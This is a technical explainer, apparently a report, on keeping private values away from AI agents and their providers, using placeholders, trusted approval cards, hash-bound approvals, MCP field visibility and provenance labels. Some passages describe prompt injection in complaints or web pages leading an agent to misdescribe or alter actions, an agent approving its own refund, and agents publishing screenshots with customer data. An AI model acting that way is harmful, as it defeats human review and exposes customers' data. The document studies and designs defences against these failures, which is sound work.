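A fake value fits wherever the real one would. Jathanna compared messages containing fake values with messages in which Microsoft's Presidio software had replaced the sensitive values with labels. On a standard measure of text similarity to the originals, the versions with fake values scored 94.85% and the labelled versions scored 81.59%. This is weak evidence that fake values are more useful, because a fake name will resemble a real name more closely than a label does, and Jathanna didn't measure whether the model's answers were better.

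A model can also treat a fake value as real. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares removing private details with replacing them. Removal had its largest advantage in tasks that involved health information. A fake diagnosis could lead the model to plan for an illness the user doesn't have, whereas a missing diagnosis might prompt it to ask.

Fake values can fail without anyone noticing. If the runtime doesn't replace `[EMAIL_1]` with the real address, the mail server will reject the placeholder, but a fake address might belong to a stranger, who would then receive the confirmation. A fake tenant ID might belong to another client, whose account would then pay the refund. Fake email addresses should therefore use domains reserved for examples, and labels such as `[CLIENT_1]`, which the payment processor can't accept, should replace tenant IDs.

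Attic Security's current version replaces each internet address with another from the same network, so that the model can still judge the location and the hosting company. This suits security analysis, but the replacement may be the address of somebody else's machine.

Another option is to replace the value with a description, such as "a residential address in a major city". The runtime cannot restore the original value from a description, and *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), which tests this method in agent systems, finds that it does not control the exposure of identifiers.

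### How much usefulness SlotGuard preserves

Xia and Park of the University of Illinois presented SlotGuard in July 2026 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML. SlotGuard replaces file paths with labels that keep the paths' structure, and replaces names, hosts and email addresses with similar typed labels. It replaces credentials with fake values in the same format. It also keeps a graph that links each protected value to its fragments, simple variants and later mentions.

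The researchers first tested whether private values still reached the model's provider. In 30 synthetic sessions with 9,229 file paths, SlotGuard removed all 20,814 characters they had marked as sensitive. Of the rewritten paths, 93.6% kept their file extension, and all kept at least one harmless part of the original. SlotGuard could still miss sensitive paths in practice. In a separate test with 30 file names, its rules found only 40% of the sensitive ones. Adding a small local model raised this to 100%, but caused some false alarms and took about 0.7 seconds each time. The rules alone process a whole agent turn in about 14 millionths of a second.

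The researchers planted 852 credentials in 200 synthetic sessions. Replacing them with typed labels still left 23.5% exposed, as did using fake values without the graph, because 200 of the credentials appeared in pieces. A search for the whole credential doesn't match a piece, but someone who reads the transcript can join the pieces. With the graph, SlotGuard exposed none. The researchers planted one split credential per session, so the 23.5% is little evidence of how often real tools split a key.

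Xia and Park then gave four models the same 200 tasks to measure how much replacing values reduced the models' usefulness. They compared SlotGuard with generic redaction and with labels modelled on VibeGuard, an open-source tool. VibeGuard's labels contain a category and a code derived from the value, so they distinguish values much as numbered labels do. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed.

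| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Kimi-K2.6 | gpt-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 93.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SlotGuard's replacements | 93.5% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 89.5% |
| VibeGuard-style labels | 31.5% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 38.5% |
| Generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Three of the models did about as well with SlotGuard as with the original values, but DeepSeek failed about one in ten of the tasks it could do with the original values. In a smaller test with 12 tasks, a local model completed ten with full SlotGuard, but only six when the researchers removed either the fake credentials or the preserved parts of paths.

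The researchers also took 40 file references from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, and turned them into 160 items in which a model had to choose the right file. The models chose correctly in 87.5% to 95% of cases with SlotGuard, compared with 26.9% to 36.9% with VibeGuard-style labels and 0% with generic redaction. However, the models didn't carry out the original tasks.

The gap between SlotGuard and simple labels is probably wider here than it would be for the billing firm. These tasks depend heavily on file paths and command syntax, whereas an email tool needs only to receive the right placeholder. Chen and colleagues report a small loss with numbered labels, which also suggests that the gap would be narrower for the firm.

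Rebinding worked for all 9,229 paths, and SlotGuard rejected all 64 invalid placeholders the researchers constructed. It safely handled 23 of 24 difficult inputs in another set. It missed `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, a usual location for the administrator's private login key on a Linux machine. That is an alarming path to miss, although the failure exposed only the key's location, not the key.

All these tests used synthetic or adapted data. Xia and Park didn't have anyone try to reconstruct hidden values from the remaining text, and they didn't compare SlotGuard with commercial secret scanners.

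### A redactor at Apache and a proxy at OVHcloud

Two organisations have built placeholder systems for their own work and chosen to hide different information. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, receives emails from people who have found security flaws. Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0003* (2026) describes a framework for agents that help with these reports. The framework replaces the names, email addresses and other details of third parties, such as a victim mentioned in the report, with identifiers like `N-a3f9d2`.

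Apache Magpie leaves the reporter's details visible because the team has to reply to them and credit the discovery. It also leaves collaborators' identities visible because they are already public, but a project can turn off this exemption. Hiding everything would also have risked damaging code excerpts and the addresses of vulnerable servers. For mailing lists that are private as a whole, placeholders aren't enough, so the framework doesn't fetch the mail unless the project has approved every model involved.

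The framework restores real names only when it passes a finished draft to the email tool, and only for identifiers in that draft. Internal status comments keep the placeholders. The table of real values stays on each contributor's computer, outside the project's files, and the rules forbid including it in any prompt.

Contributors can get matching identifiers without sharing this table because the framework computes each identifier from the value with SHA-256, a public hash function, and normally keeps 24 bits of the result. Unlike SlotGuard's formula, this uses no secret key, so anyone who suspects that `N-a3f9d2` is a certain person can compute the identifier for that name and compare. Even without a guess, someone could try all 4.3 billion IPv4 internet addresses and narrow an original address down to about 256 candidates.

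The redactor also doesn't detect personal data itself. After fetching the email, the procedure that the agent follows has to list each value to replace. Redaction is a separate step because the agent's software, Claude Code, can't yet transform a tool result before the model receives it. If the agent fetches the email with an ordinary tool call, the model therefore appears to receive the original once, which would conflict with the framework's goal of keeping third-party details out of every model's context.

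In OVHcloud's *Protect sensitive data from AI agents with a redaction proxy*, the engineer whose script had produced `<PRIVATE_IP>` describes its successor, Pookie, a proxy that runs outside the agent. All traffic between an employee's AI tool and the model provider passes through Pookie, which sends the provider placeholders such as `[IP #1]` and `[SECRET #1]` and restores the real values in the reply. Pookie blocks any request it can't check.

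A proxy like this can protect many AI tools without changes to each one. But Xia and Park point out that network proxies see only the finished request to the provider, so they can't easily check which tool will use a value or whether the task permits that use. Pookie restores values before the reply reaches the agent, so an approval card can show the real action, but the agent's own log may also store the values.

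Pookie tends to hide too much rather than too little. In a live demonstration, it misidentified a search pattern as a password and replaced it. It can still miss a password made of ordinary words. It also doesn't cover personal names or postal addresses, so the billing firm would need another way to protect them.

### What placeholders still reveal

A typed label reveals what it hides. `[API_KEY_1]` tells the provider that the session contained a key, and `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf` shows that the firm has a sensitive legal document. Fake credentials avoid the label, but their format can reveal the type anyway. SlotGuard draws each one at random:

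$$z_v \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(\mathcal{F}_{m(v)})$$

Here $m(v)$ is the features of the secret that SlotGuard keeps, such as its length, prefix and allowed characters. $\mathcal{F}_{m(v)}$ is the set of all strings with those features, and $z_v$ is the fake value, drawn uniformly at random from that set. The fake therefore reveals only these features of the secret, although a prefix can still identify the company that issued the key.

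The model needs to know when two complaints in a session concern the same person, so both use the same placeholder, such as `[PERSON_1]`, but this also shows the connection to the provider. SlotGuard uses a new key for each session, so its identifiers don't match across sessions. Apache Magpie's identifiers stay the same on every machine and in every run, so a reader could follow one unnamed person through years of reports.

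The surrounding text can reveal a hidden value. Jathanna asked a model, Claude Haiku, to recover 196 hidden values from 100 messages. It recovered three, two of them place names, when labels replaced the values, and none when fake values did. Three recoveries are too few to show a reliable difference. The fake values have no statistical relationship to the originals, so Jathanna argues that a stronger model would do no better against them. But a stronger model might still infer the originals from the rest of the message, which is real.

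If a customer writes that she runs the only bakery in her village and paid EUR 1,840.00 for a new oven, a neighbour could identify her even if the runtime replaces her name. SurrogateShield warns users about some revealing combinations, such as a postcode, date of birth and gender, and replaces all the parts. Few systems could detect that the bakery identifies her. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) criticises methods that replace words without considering their meaning for this general weakness, and argues that people often overestimate them. The billing firm can reduce the exposure by sending the model only the sentences about the refund, but it then has to trust its own code, or a model on its own machines, to choose them.

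## Showing the reviewer the action that will run

A placeholder that keeps an address from the model also hides it from anyone who reads the model's call. If the approval card shows an email to `[EMAIL_1]`, the reviewer can't tell who will receive it. The refund call contains only INV-208 and EUR 1,840.00, so a card copied from it would not show which client the refund involves.

A summary by the model could not supply the missing information, because the model has never seen tn_4471. The model may also misdescribe its own call, by mistake or because someone planted an instruction in the complaint. Yet many coding agents ask for approval with a description they wrote themselves, according to *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026). The reviewer approves that description, but the runtime executes the call, which may differ from it.

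The runtime should build the reviewer's card from the completed call, using code that neither the model nor any document it reads can change. Before building the card, it has to add the tenant and the credential label and replace any placeholders with the real values. If an action needs approval, this rebinding has to happen before the pause, and only the key itself can be added afterwards.

Weng calls the goal consent integrity and defines it by four conditions:

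1. Trusted code computes the description from the action itself, not from anything the agent wrote about it.
2. The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go and what the action will destroy.
3. The agent can't draw on the card, cover it or answer it.
4. The approval permits that action and no other.

The idea comes from digital signatures, where the document on the screen has to match the one the person signs. Hardware wallets for cryptocurrency apply it by sending the transaction details straight from a protected chip to a small screen, so a compromised computer can't alter them on the way.

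### A refund card, field by field

The table shows a card for the refund, with an invented name for the client.

| Field | What the reviewer sees | Where the runtime gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund an invoice | The firm's own list of tools |
| Client | Harrow Kitchen Supply (tn_4471) | The tenant in the completed call, and the client records for the name |
| Invoice | INV-208, paid in full, no earlier refund | The model's call, and the invoice records for its status |
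| Amount | EUR 1,840.00 | The model's call |
| Paid to | M. Keller, by the original payment method | The invoice records |
| Credential | refunds-prod, owned by the payments team. Can refund live payments. Cannot make other payments | The label in the completed call, and the key's settings at the processor |
| Dollar amount charged | Not known until the processor converts it | The tool's description |
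| Customer's request | The relevant sentences of the complaint, word for word | The complaint record |
| Agent's reason | "The customer returned the goods." Marked as written by the agent | The model |

The client's name lets the reviewer compare the card with the complaint, and the identifier distinguishes clients with similar names. The runtime must look up the name from the tenant in the completed call. If it took the name from the complaint, the card would show the right client even when a fault had carried the wrong tenant into the call, and the reviewer would again approve a refund from the wrong account.

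For the credential, the reviewer has to judge what the key permits. Showing the key or its last four characters doesn't help with that, and the label already identifies the key. The permissions should come from the processor, because a label is only a name that someone chose. A key called refunds-test might work on live accounts, but a reviewer who saw only the label would expect nothing to happen. With the owner's name, the reviewer knows whom to ask if the permissions look too broad.

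The card should keep the agent's reason, since it can explain why the refund is due. It should show the reason separately from the facts and as plain text, so that formatting in the model's answer can't imitate another field. It should treat text from the customer the same way. A short label beside each value could also show who supplied it.

The card contains a copy of sensitive data, so the runtime should show it only to reviewers authorized to act for that client. If the firm alerts reviewers by email or phone, it can tell them only that a refund is waiting and keep the details on the card.

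### When code can't explain the action

The refund card is easy to build because `refund_invoice` has a few fields with fixed meanings. Computer commands that an agent writes itself are much harder to describe, since one short command can start a program that does almost anything. Weng built a prototype that reads such commands and lists their dangerous effects. It marks a command as uninspectable if it can't determine what the command does, and only commands it classifies as harmless run without a prompt.

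Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 commands from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary programs. It identified a danger in 405 of them and marked 792 as uninspectable. The other 133 (10.0%) would have run without a prompt, and all of them used a program on the prototype's list of trusted tools. Of 28,798 examples of normal use from a public collection of help pages, it marked 87.0% as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on the trusted list. A longer list would reduce these prompts but let more harmful commands through.

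A reviewer who was warned that almost every command was uninspectable would probably stop reading the warnings. The prototype also covers only part of consent integrity. Weng assumes that the agent can't bypass the checks or tamper with the card, but didn't build either protection. The result is a reason for the billing firm to give its agent narrow tools such as `refund_invoice` instead of a command line, since code can then be used to generate explanations of nearly everything the agent does.

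### Getting the card to the reviewer

If the firm runs its own approval page, it can easily keep the card from the model. The runtime sends the card to the reviewer's browser and leaves it out of the model's context. After the reviewer approves or refuses the refund, the runtime sends the model only that decision.

Many firms instead offer their tools inside somebody else's client, such as ChatGPT or a code editor, and there the firm doesn't control what reaches the model. MCP Apps, an extension of the Model Context Protocol, lets a tool show a widget in such a client, a widget being a small web page inside the conversation. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* (2026) announced it in January as the protocol's first official extension. A tool result can then have three parts:

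```json
{
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "Refund prepared. Waiting for approval." }
  ],
  "structuredContent": { "invoice": "INV-208", "amount": "EUR 1,840.00" },
  "_meta": {
    "card": {
      "client": "Harrow Kitchen Supply",
      "tenant": "tn_4471",
      "credential": "refunds-prod"
    }
  }
}
```

In ChatGPT, both the model and the widget receive `content` and `structuredContent`, and both fields appear in the transcript. Only the widget receives `_meta`, according to OpenAI's *Reference*, so the tenant and the credential label belong there. ChatGPT still has to receive `_meta` to forward it to the widget, so the field is unsuitable for a value that OpenAI shouldn't hold.

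A tool result also arrives only after the tool has run, which is too late for an approval. ChatGPT's own confirmation step doesn't solve this, because the widget receives the call's arguments only after the user has approved it. The firm can instead split the refund between two tools. The model calls `prepare_refund`, which stores the refund without paying it and returns the card in `_meta`. The reviewer then presses a button in the widget that calls `approve_refund`. The `visibility` setting can make `approve_refund` available to the widget but not to the model.

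The client has to respect the `visibility` setting. If it didn't, the model could approve its own refund. The documentation of the protocol's Ruby library, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps*, makes the client responsible for obtaining consent to actions that a widget starts, and the firm's server receives only ordinary tool calls. Nothing in the protocol guarantees the server that a person pressed the button. For payments, it's safer to have the widget open the firm's own approval page, where the reviewer signs in.

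#### What clients do with the other fields

OpenAI sends the model both `content` and `structuredContent`, as described above, so putting a value in `structuredContent` does not hide it from the model there. Developers might reasonably expect it to, because the official guidance in Model Context Protocol's *@modelcontextprotocol/ext-apps* describes `content` as text for the model and `structuredContent` as data for the widget, a split that avoids "bloating the model's context".

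The survey *Structured Content vs Content* examined the source code of 19 open-source clients to see which fields they pass to the model. Ten, including Cline, Gemini CLI and LibreChat, pass only `content`. Four, including Codex and VS Code, pass `structuredContent` and drop the text when a result has both. Another four, including OpenCode, pass both. The last one, hermes-agent, passes both when it gets both, and uses `structuredContent` alone when `content` is empty. A tenant ID in `structuredContent` would therefore stay hidden from the model in ten clients and reach it in nine.

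Some clients also have a second route for code that the model writes, and that route can treat the fields differently. The survey leaves out closed products and doesn't count what happens to `_meta`. A count of `_meta` handling would be useful because some of the clients that pass on both fields convert the whole result to text, and may well include `_meta` too.

Clients can also fail by withholding data from the widget. On Cursor's forum, James, in *MCP Apps*, reported in April 2026 that Cursor removed `_meta` before the widget received it, although Claude Desktop and VS Code forwarded it. A Cursor employee reproduced the fault, and another developer later found it in a newer version. The fault keeps the tenant from the model but also removes it from the card, so a widget should disable its approval button if any field is missing. James warned that the fault pushes developers to put the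 widget's data in fields that the model can see. The other developer's workaround was a second tool that the widget calls for the data, but this adds a model turn and an approval for each view.

The rules on which fields the model should see may stay unclear for some time. The protocol's core maintainers deferred SEP-2200, a proposal to clarify those rules, in May 2026, according to the forum report *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*.

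Frameworks that the firm runs itself offer stronger separation. According to a forum answer in *Why can the model see the structured content*, LangChain puts `content` in the message to the model and keeps `structuredContent` in a separate field, `artifact`, for the application's code. The firm can read and test this code.

| Channel | What keeps the value from the model | Does it enforce the separation? |
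|---|---|---|
| The firm's own approval page | The firm's runtime leaves the card out of the model context | Yes |
| LangChain's `artifact` field | The framework, running on the firm's machines | Yes, unless the firm's code copies it into a message |
| `_meta` in ChatGPT | OpenAI's software | OpenAI does, and the firm has to rely on it |
| `_meta` in other clients | Each client's own code | No, it only requests separation |
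| The `visibility` setting | Each client's own code | No, it only requests that the client hide the tool |
| `structuredContent` | Nothing consistent | No |

A firm that uses `_meta` should therefore test each client and each new version with a harmless made-up value instead of a real tenant.

### Approving one fixed call

A correct card is of little use if the call can change after the reviewer has read it. Binding ensures that the approval permits only the call on the card. It usually relies on a hash, a short code that a program computes from a text and that changes if any character of the text changes:

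$$h = \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{canon}(c))$$

Here $c$ is the completed call, and $\mathrm{canon}$ writes it in a standard form with the fields in a fixed order, so that the same call always gives the same hash. SHA-256 is the hash function, and $h$ is the result. The refund then goes through these steps:

1. The runtime completes the call and stores it where neither the model nor the reviewer's browser can change it. It adds a random approval number and an expiry time.
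2. It computes the hash of the stored call, builds the card from the same stored call, and sends both to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer approves. The browser returns the hash, and the runtime records who approved it and when.
4. The runtime computes the hash again and compares it with the approved one. It also checks that the approval hasn't expired and that nobody has used it before.
5. It marks the approval as used, fetches the key and runs the stored call. It takes no arguments from the model or the browser at this point.

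The hash has to cover the injected tenant, which the AI SDK's signature leaves out, as well as the model's arguments. If staff gave the key behind the label refunds-prod wider permissions while the card was waiting, the label and the hash would stay the same. Including a version number for the key's settings would reveal the change.

The random number also keeps the hash from revealing the tenant. Without it, someone who read the transcript and knew the invoice and the amount could hash each possible tenant with them and look for a match, as with Apache Magpie's identifiers. The runtime should therefore keep the number out of the transcript.

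This method also suits long content. Course slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that publishes a makeup quiz. The reviewer approves a record with the course, the students, the opening times and a hash of the questions, so any later change to the questions invalidates the approval. The record also includes the preconditions that the quiz is unpublished and no student has attempted it.

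Preconditions matter because the same call can have a different effect later. If a colleague refunds INV-208 by hand while the card is waiting, the stored call still matches its hash, but running it might pay the customer twice. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and measures it in four simulated settings, using 1,377 actions that language models proposed. With approvals tied to the tool, the session or the arguments, 7.8% of the proposals ended in an unsafe effect broader than the one the user approved. None did with EffectGuard, a program that tries out the action without committing it, shows the user the effects, and checks them again just before execution.

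The risk was substantially higher with tools that accept references whose meaning can change, such as "the latest invoice". The refund tool avoids some of this risk by requiring an invoice number. The runtime should also check just before payment that INV-208 is still paid and has no refund. Replacing every reference with its current value before approval helps, but this was possible in only 49.0% of the study's cases. Even then, it failed when a default setting or the target of a reference changed.

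Some databases can hold a change for inspection before making it permanent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) uses this to compare what an invoice update did with what the user had approved. If the two differ, the system reverses the update and records the rejection, so that later steps don't continue as if the update had worked. This would protect the firm's own records. A payment that has left the client's account is harder to reverse, so the checks on a refund have to happen before it is sent.

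### Testing a trusted card in a browser

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a card for browsers in which a model clicks and types for the user. Just before the model submits a form, the browser reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form itself, not from the button's label or the model's description of the action. The browser shows these details in its own interface, which the web page can't alter, and makes "Deny" the most prominent button.

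The card also shows a warning if the user's instruction didn't mention the recipient or amount, or if the user asked only for information and the model is about to submit something. When the user approves, the browser records the recipient and amount, then blocks the outgoing request if either is different.

The researchers tested this on 24 scenarios, 13 with hostile web pages and 11 with ordinary tasks. They compared the card to having no approval step and to a normal confirmation box that took its wording from the page.

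| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Confirmation worded by the page | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The confirmation box barely helped, because its text came from the page that was misleading the agent. The card stopped every attack with almost no drop in completed tasks, but the user had to answer about one card per ordinary task.

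However, the researchers used fixed rules in place of human reviewers. The simulated user of the confirmation box refused only when the text mentioned an alarming action that wasn't part of the task. The simulated user of the card refused whenever the card carried a warning. The 0% therefore shows that someone who always obeyed the warnings would have been safe, but not how often real people would obey them. The warnings also weren't the only protection, since the browser's final comparison stopped the request when a page changed the recipient after approval.

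The evidence is also narrow, because two of the five models in the main comparison account for 248 of its 293 trials. Irshad and colleagues do not systematically test pages that change after approval, leaving that to later work. The warning rule wouldn't transfer directly to the refund, because a customer's complaint rarely names the tenant, so the runtime has to compare tn_4471 with the firm's records.

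### What people do with more information

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval screens on people, focusing on actions that look harmless until the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, but the agent built the file from the full invoice rows.

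The review screen quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and describes the combined effect in a sentence or two above the buttons. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind each claim. The reviewer then judges whether the action breaks the restriction.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions.

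| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The restriction and a log of events in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

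Participants made fewer unsafe approvals on the screens with more information, which supports showing the reviewer the full call. They also took longer on those screens, approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, and rated the two fullest screens as considerably more work than the short description.

The evidence that organising the facts helped is less certain. After adjustment for differences among participants and scenarios, the consequence screen had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the screen may have made no difference. Decisions were about five seconds faster with the consequence screen, and the interval for that difference only just excluded zero. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

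The consequence screen gave no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one short statement may be too compressed for these cases.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe. At a billing firm, where nearly every refund is legitimate, reviewers may get used to approving and miss more of the bad ones. The participants also weren't professional reviewers, and the study didn't compare showing real sensitive values with showing placeholders. Still, the study gives the firm a reason to add one line to the refund card: "This will take EUR 1,840.00 from Harrow Kitchen Supply and pay it to M. Keller."

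Such a line has to come from records, which can be incomplete. In a separate test without participants, the program that traces the events detected 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and flagged the other six as having too little evidence to judge. The card should show when records are missing, since reviewers may trust a confidently worded sentence more than a log.

### What the reviewer sends back

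The reviewer now knows things that the model doesn't, and the runtime usually passes the reviewer's answer to the model. Suppose the reviewer refuses the refund and writes, "Wrong client, this belongs to Harrow Kitchen Supply." If the runtime adds the comment to the model's context, the client's name reaches the model and its provider.

An argument that the reviewer edits can also expose a sensitive value to the model. If the reviewer corrects m.keller@example.com to another address, many runtimes would put the corrected call, including the full new address, in the history so that the model has a record of what happened.

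Widgets can also send data back to the model. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Reference* lists one command that posts a message to the conversation and another that updates the context the model can see. ChatGPT also lets a widget save its state, with separate fields for `modelContent` and `privateContent`. A developer who sends the whole card through one of these commands, or saves it in `modelContent`, exposes the values that `_meta` had kept from the model.

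The runtime can prevent most of this by splitting the reviewer's answer. The reviewer chooses a reason from a short list, such as "wrong client", "wrong amount" or "staff will take over", and the model receives only that reason. Any free-text comment goes to colleagues and stays out of the model's context. If the reviewer edits the recipient's address, the runtime adds the new address to the session table and tells the model that the recipient is now `[EMAIL_2]`. It also has to build a new card and get a new approval, because the old hash no longer matches.

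Fixed reasons give the model less information than written comments. If it is told only that the client was wrong, it can't correct the refund, but a member of staff has to fix the client anyway because the model never chose it. When the model needs an explanation, the firm can allow comments and scan them for known sensitive values. A scan would catch "Harrow Kitchen Supply" but might miss "the kitchen people in Leeds".

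### Reviewers that are models

Some systems let a second model approve actions, because people are slow and tire of prompts. That model reads the approval card, so if an outside provider runs it, the provider receives the tenant, the customer's name and the recipient, even though the runtime kept them from the first model. The firm has to treat an automated reviewer as another model, with its own context and logs.

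Giving an automated approver a card with placeholders protects the values but makes its decisions worse. For example, it can't check that a complaint and a refund concern the same client if it sees `[CLIENT_1]` in one and a name in the other. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) found in *Approve What, Exactly?* that cards built by trusted code improved automated approvers' decisions, while placeholders in the test material caused many false refusals.

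A firm could run the second model on its own machines, where it can read the real values. Or ordinary code could do the exact comparisons and give the model only the results, such as "client matches the complaint: yes". The model would then judge whether the complaint justifies a refund, and for that it needs the customer's account of events but not the tenant.

Neither arrangement makes the second model reliable. Weng cites an independent test in which the automatic approval mode of Claude Code, a coding agent, missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when the limits of the user's permission were unclear. A person should still decide whether to approve large refunds.

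### Evidence that the agent publishes

An agent can also expose sensitive values by trying to help the reviewer. In PixelLeak, which Corvin reported, coding agents posted screenshots where anyone could see them, to show reviewers what the agents had done.

Screenshots are hard to protect with the methods described so far. A screenshot may show an entire page of customer records when the reviewer needs one line, and a text filter for tn_4471 won't find it in an image. The agent also chose where to put the images. If refund reviewers need pictures, the runtime should make that choice instead. It can capture only the relevant part of the screen, store the image where the reviewer has to sign in, and attach it to the card. It should also keep the image out of the model's context unless the model needs it for the task.

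## Labelling where each value came from

A reviewer can miss a mistake even when a refund card shows every argument exactly as the runtime will send it. Suppose a staff member typed "Refund the delivery charge on INV-208", and the model requested a refund of the invoice total, EUR 1,840.00. The reviewer sees that the amount matches the invoice and approves the refund. The card would look the same if staff had asked for a full refund, or if the model had copied the figure from the customer's email. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer needs to know whether staff stated the amount, the model wrote it, a tool returned it or the runtime added it.

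A provenance label records who or what supplied a value. The reviewer can read it on the card, and code can use it too, for example to refuse a payment whose recipient came from an email.

### Five labels for one refund

The billing firm can manage with five labels.

| Label | Who or what supplied the value | Does the firm trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The signed-in member of staff typed or selected it | Yes |
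| Runtime | The runtime took it from the session or the firm's settings | Yes |
| Records | A tool returned it from records that outsiders can't edit | Yes |
| Outside | A tool returned it, but an outsider wrote it | No |
| Model | The model wrote it | Only as far as the least trusted text the model had read |

Tool results need two labels because one tool can return both the firm's data and text written by a customer. For example, looking up a complaint returns the firm's case number along with the customer's words. If both were labelled "Tool", an instruction planted in the complaint would look as reliable as the case number.

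The model wrote both arguments of the refund call, so the reviewer learns little about the amount from the label "Model" alone. The runtime can also search the material it sent to the model and show where the same value appears. A match suggests a source but doesn't prove it, since EUR 1,840.00 may be in both the invoice and the email. Placeholders are more reliable because if the model passes `[EMAIL_1]`, the runtime can look up the source in the session table.

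The next table labels every field of the refund card. "Model" in the third column includes the model's provider. The reviewer needs to see only the labels, and the runtime uses the last two columns.

| Field | Label | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: refund an invoice | Model | Model, processor, reviewer, auditor | No, the model had read the complaint |
| Client: Harrow Kitchen Supply (tn_4471) | Runtime for the identifier, Records for the name | Processor, reviewer, auditor | Yes |
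| Invoice: INV-208 | Model, with a match in Records | Model, processor, reviewer, auditor | Only after a check |
| Invoice status: paid, no earlier refund | Records | Model, reviewer, auditor | Yes |
| Amount: EUR 1,840.00 | Model, with matches in Records and Outside | Model, processor, reviewer, auditor | Only after a check |
| Paid to: M. Keller | Records | Processor, reviewer, auditor | Yes |
| Credential: refunds-prod and its permissions | Runtime for the label, Records for the permissions | Reviewer, auditor | Yes |
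| Dollar amount charged | None until the processor supplies it | Processor, reviewer, auditor | Not yet known |
| Customer's request | Outside | Model, reviewer, auditor | No |
| Agent's reason | Model | Model, reviewer, auditor | No |

### Who may read a value, and how far to trust it

Confidentiality concerns who may read a value, and integrity concerns how far its source can be trusted. The two are independent. The tenant ID tn_4471 comes from a trusted source, but the model may not read it. The model may read the customer's email, but nobody should treat it as a reliable instruction. If the firm labelled both values "restricted", the runtime would have to either hide the email from the model, which could then not assess the complaint, or show it the tenant ID.

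Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, therefore give each value a label with two parts. When code combines two values, the result keeps the strictest reading limit and the least trusted source. *APPA* (2026) puts this rule in one formula:

$$(R, t) \wedge (R', t') = (R \cap R',\ \min(t, t'))$$

Here $R$ and $R'$ are the sets of readers permitted to see the two values, and $t$ and $t'$ are the values' trust levels. $R \cap R'$ contains only the readers in both sets.

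Suppose the runtime writes a note that joins the client's name with a sentence from the customer's email: "Harrow Kitchen Supply. The customer writes: the oven arrived broken." Let 1 mean trusted and 0 untrusted. The client's name has the label ({processor, reviewer, auditor}, 1), and the email has ({model, reviewer, auditor}, 0). The note then gets:

$$(\{\text{reviewer}, \text{auditor}\},\ 0)$$

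The runtime may show this note to the reviewer but can't give it to the model, because the note contains the client's name. It also can't send the note to the payment processor, which has no permission to read the customer's email. Although the name came from a trusted source, no code should act on the note as a whole. The runtime can avoid these restrictions by keeping the two values in separate fields and joining them only on the reviewer's screen.

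*SPA* (2026) also labels decisions by applying the combining rule to any step that runs only if some condition holds. If the agent issues a refund because an email describes a broken oven, the refund is untrusted even if every argument came from the firm's records. That seems right, since the customer may be lying. But almost every refund starts with a complaint, so a firm that blocks untrusted actions needs a reviewer who can make exceptions, or it will block almost every refund.

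### How CaMeL and FIDES carry labels

CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, use ordinary code to keep track of the labels. If the model had to copy the labels along with the data, it could drop or change them.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, has a model write a program from the user's request, then runs it in a custom Python interpreter. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) explains that the interpreter tracks labels on the data. According to the formal account in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), each label lists the sources that have influenced a value and the components that may read it.

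CaMeL's interpreter accepts only part of Python, so the model can't define its own functions, for example. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that CaMeL's plan also can't depend on what the tools return. That would be awkward for an agent that has to read a complaint before deciding what to do. A later system, *CaMeLoT* (2026), builds on CaMeL by checking the program's possible paths before it runs. It also gives each derived value the strictest label among the values it depends on.

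FIDES is the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. It lets the model plan one step at a time:

1. A tool returns data, and code around the tool attaches a label to each field as metadata.
2. The runtime compares each field's label with the label of the model context. If the field is more restricted, the runtime stores it and gives the model a variable name instead.
3. The model writes a tool call, which can include variable names as arguments.
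4. The runtime replaces the names with the stored values, which still have their labels.
5. The runtime checks the labels against the tool's policy. A payment may require that the model chose it in a trusted context. A tool that sends data out may require that every recipient is a permitted reader.

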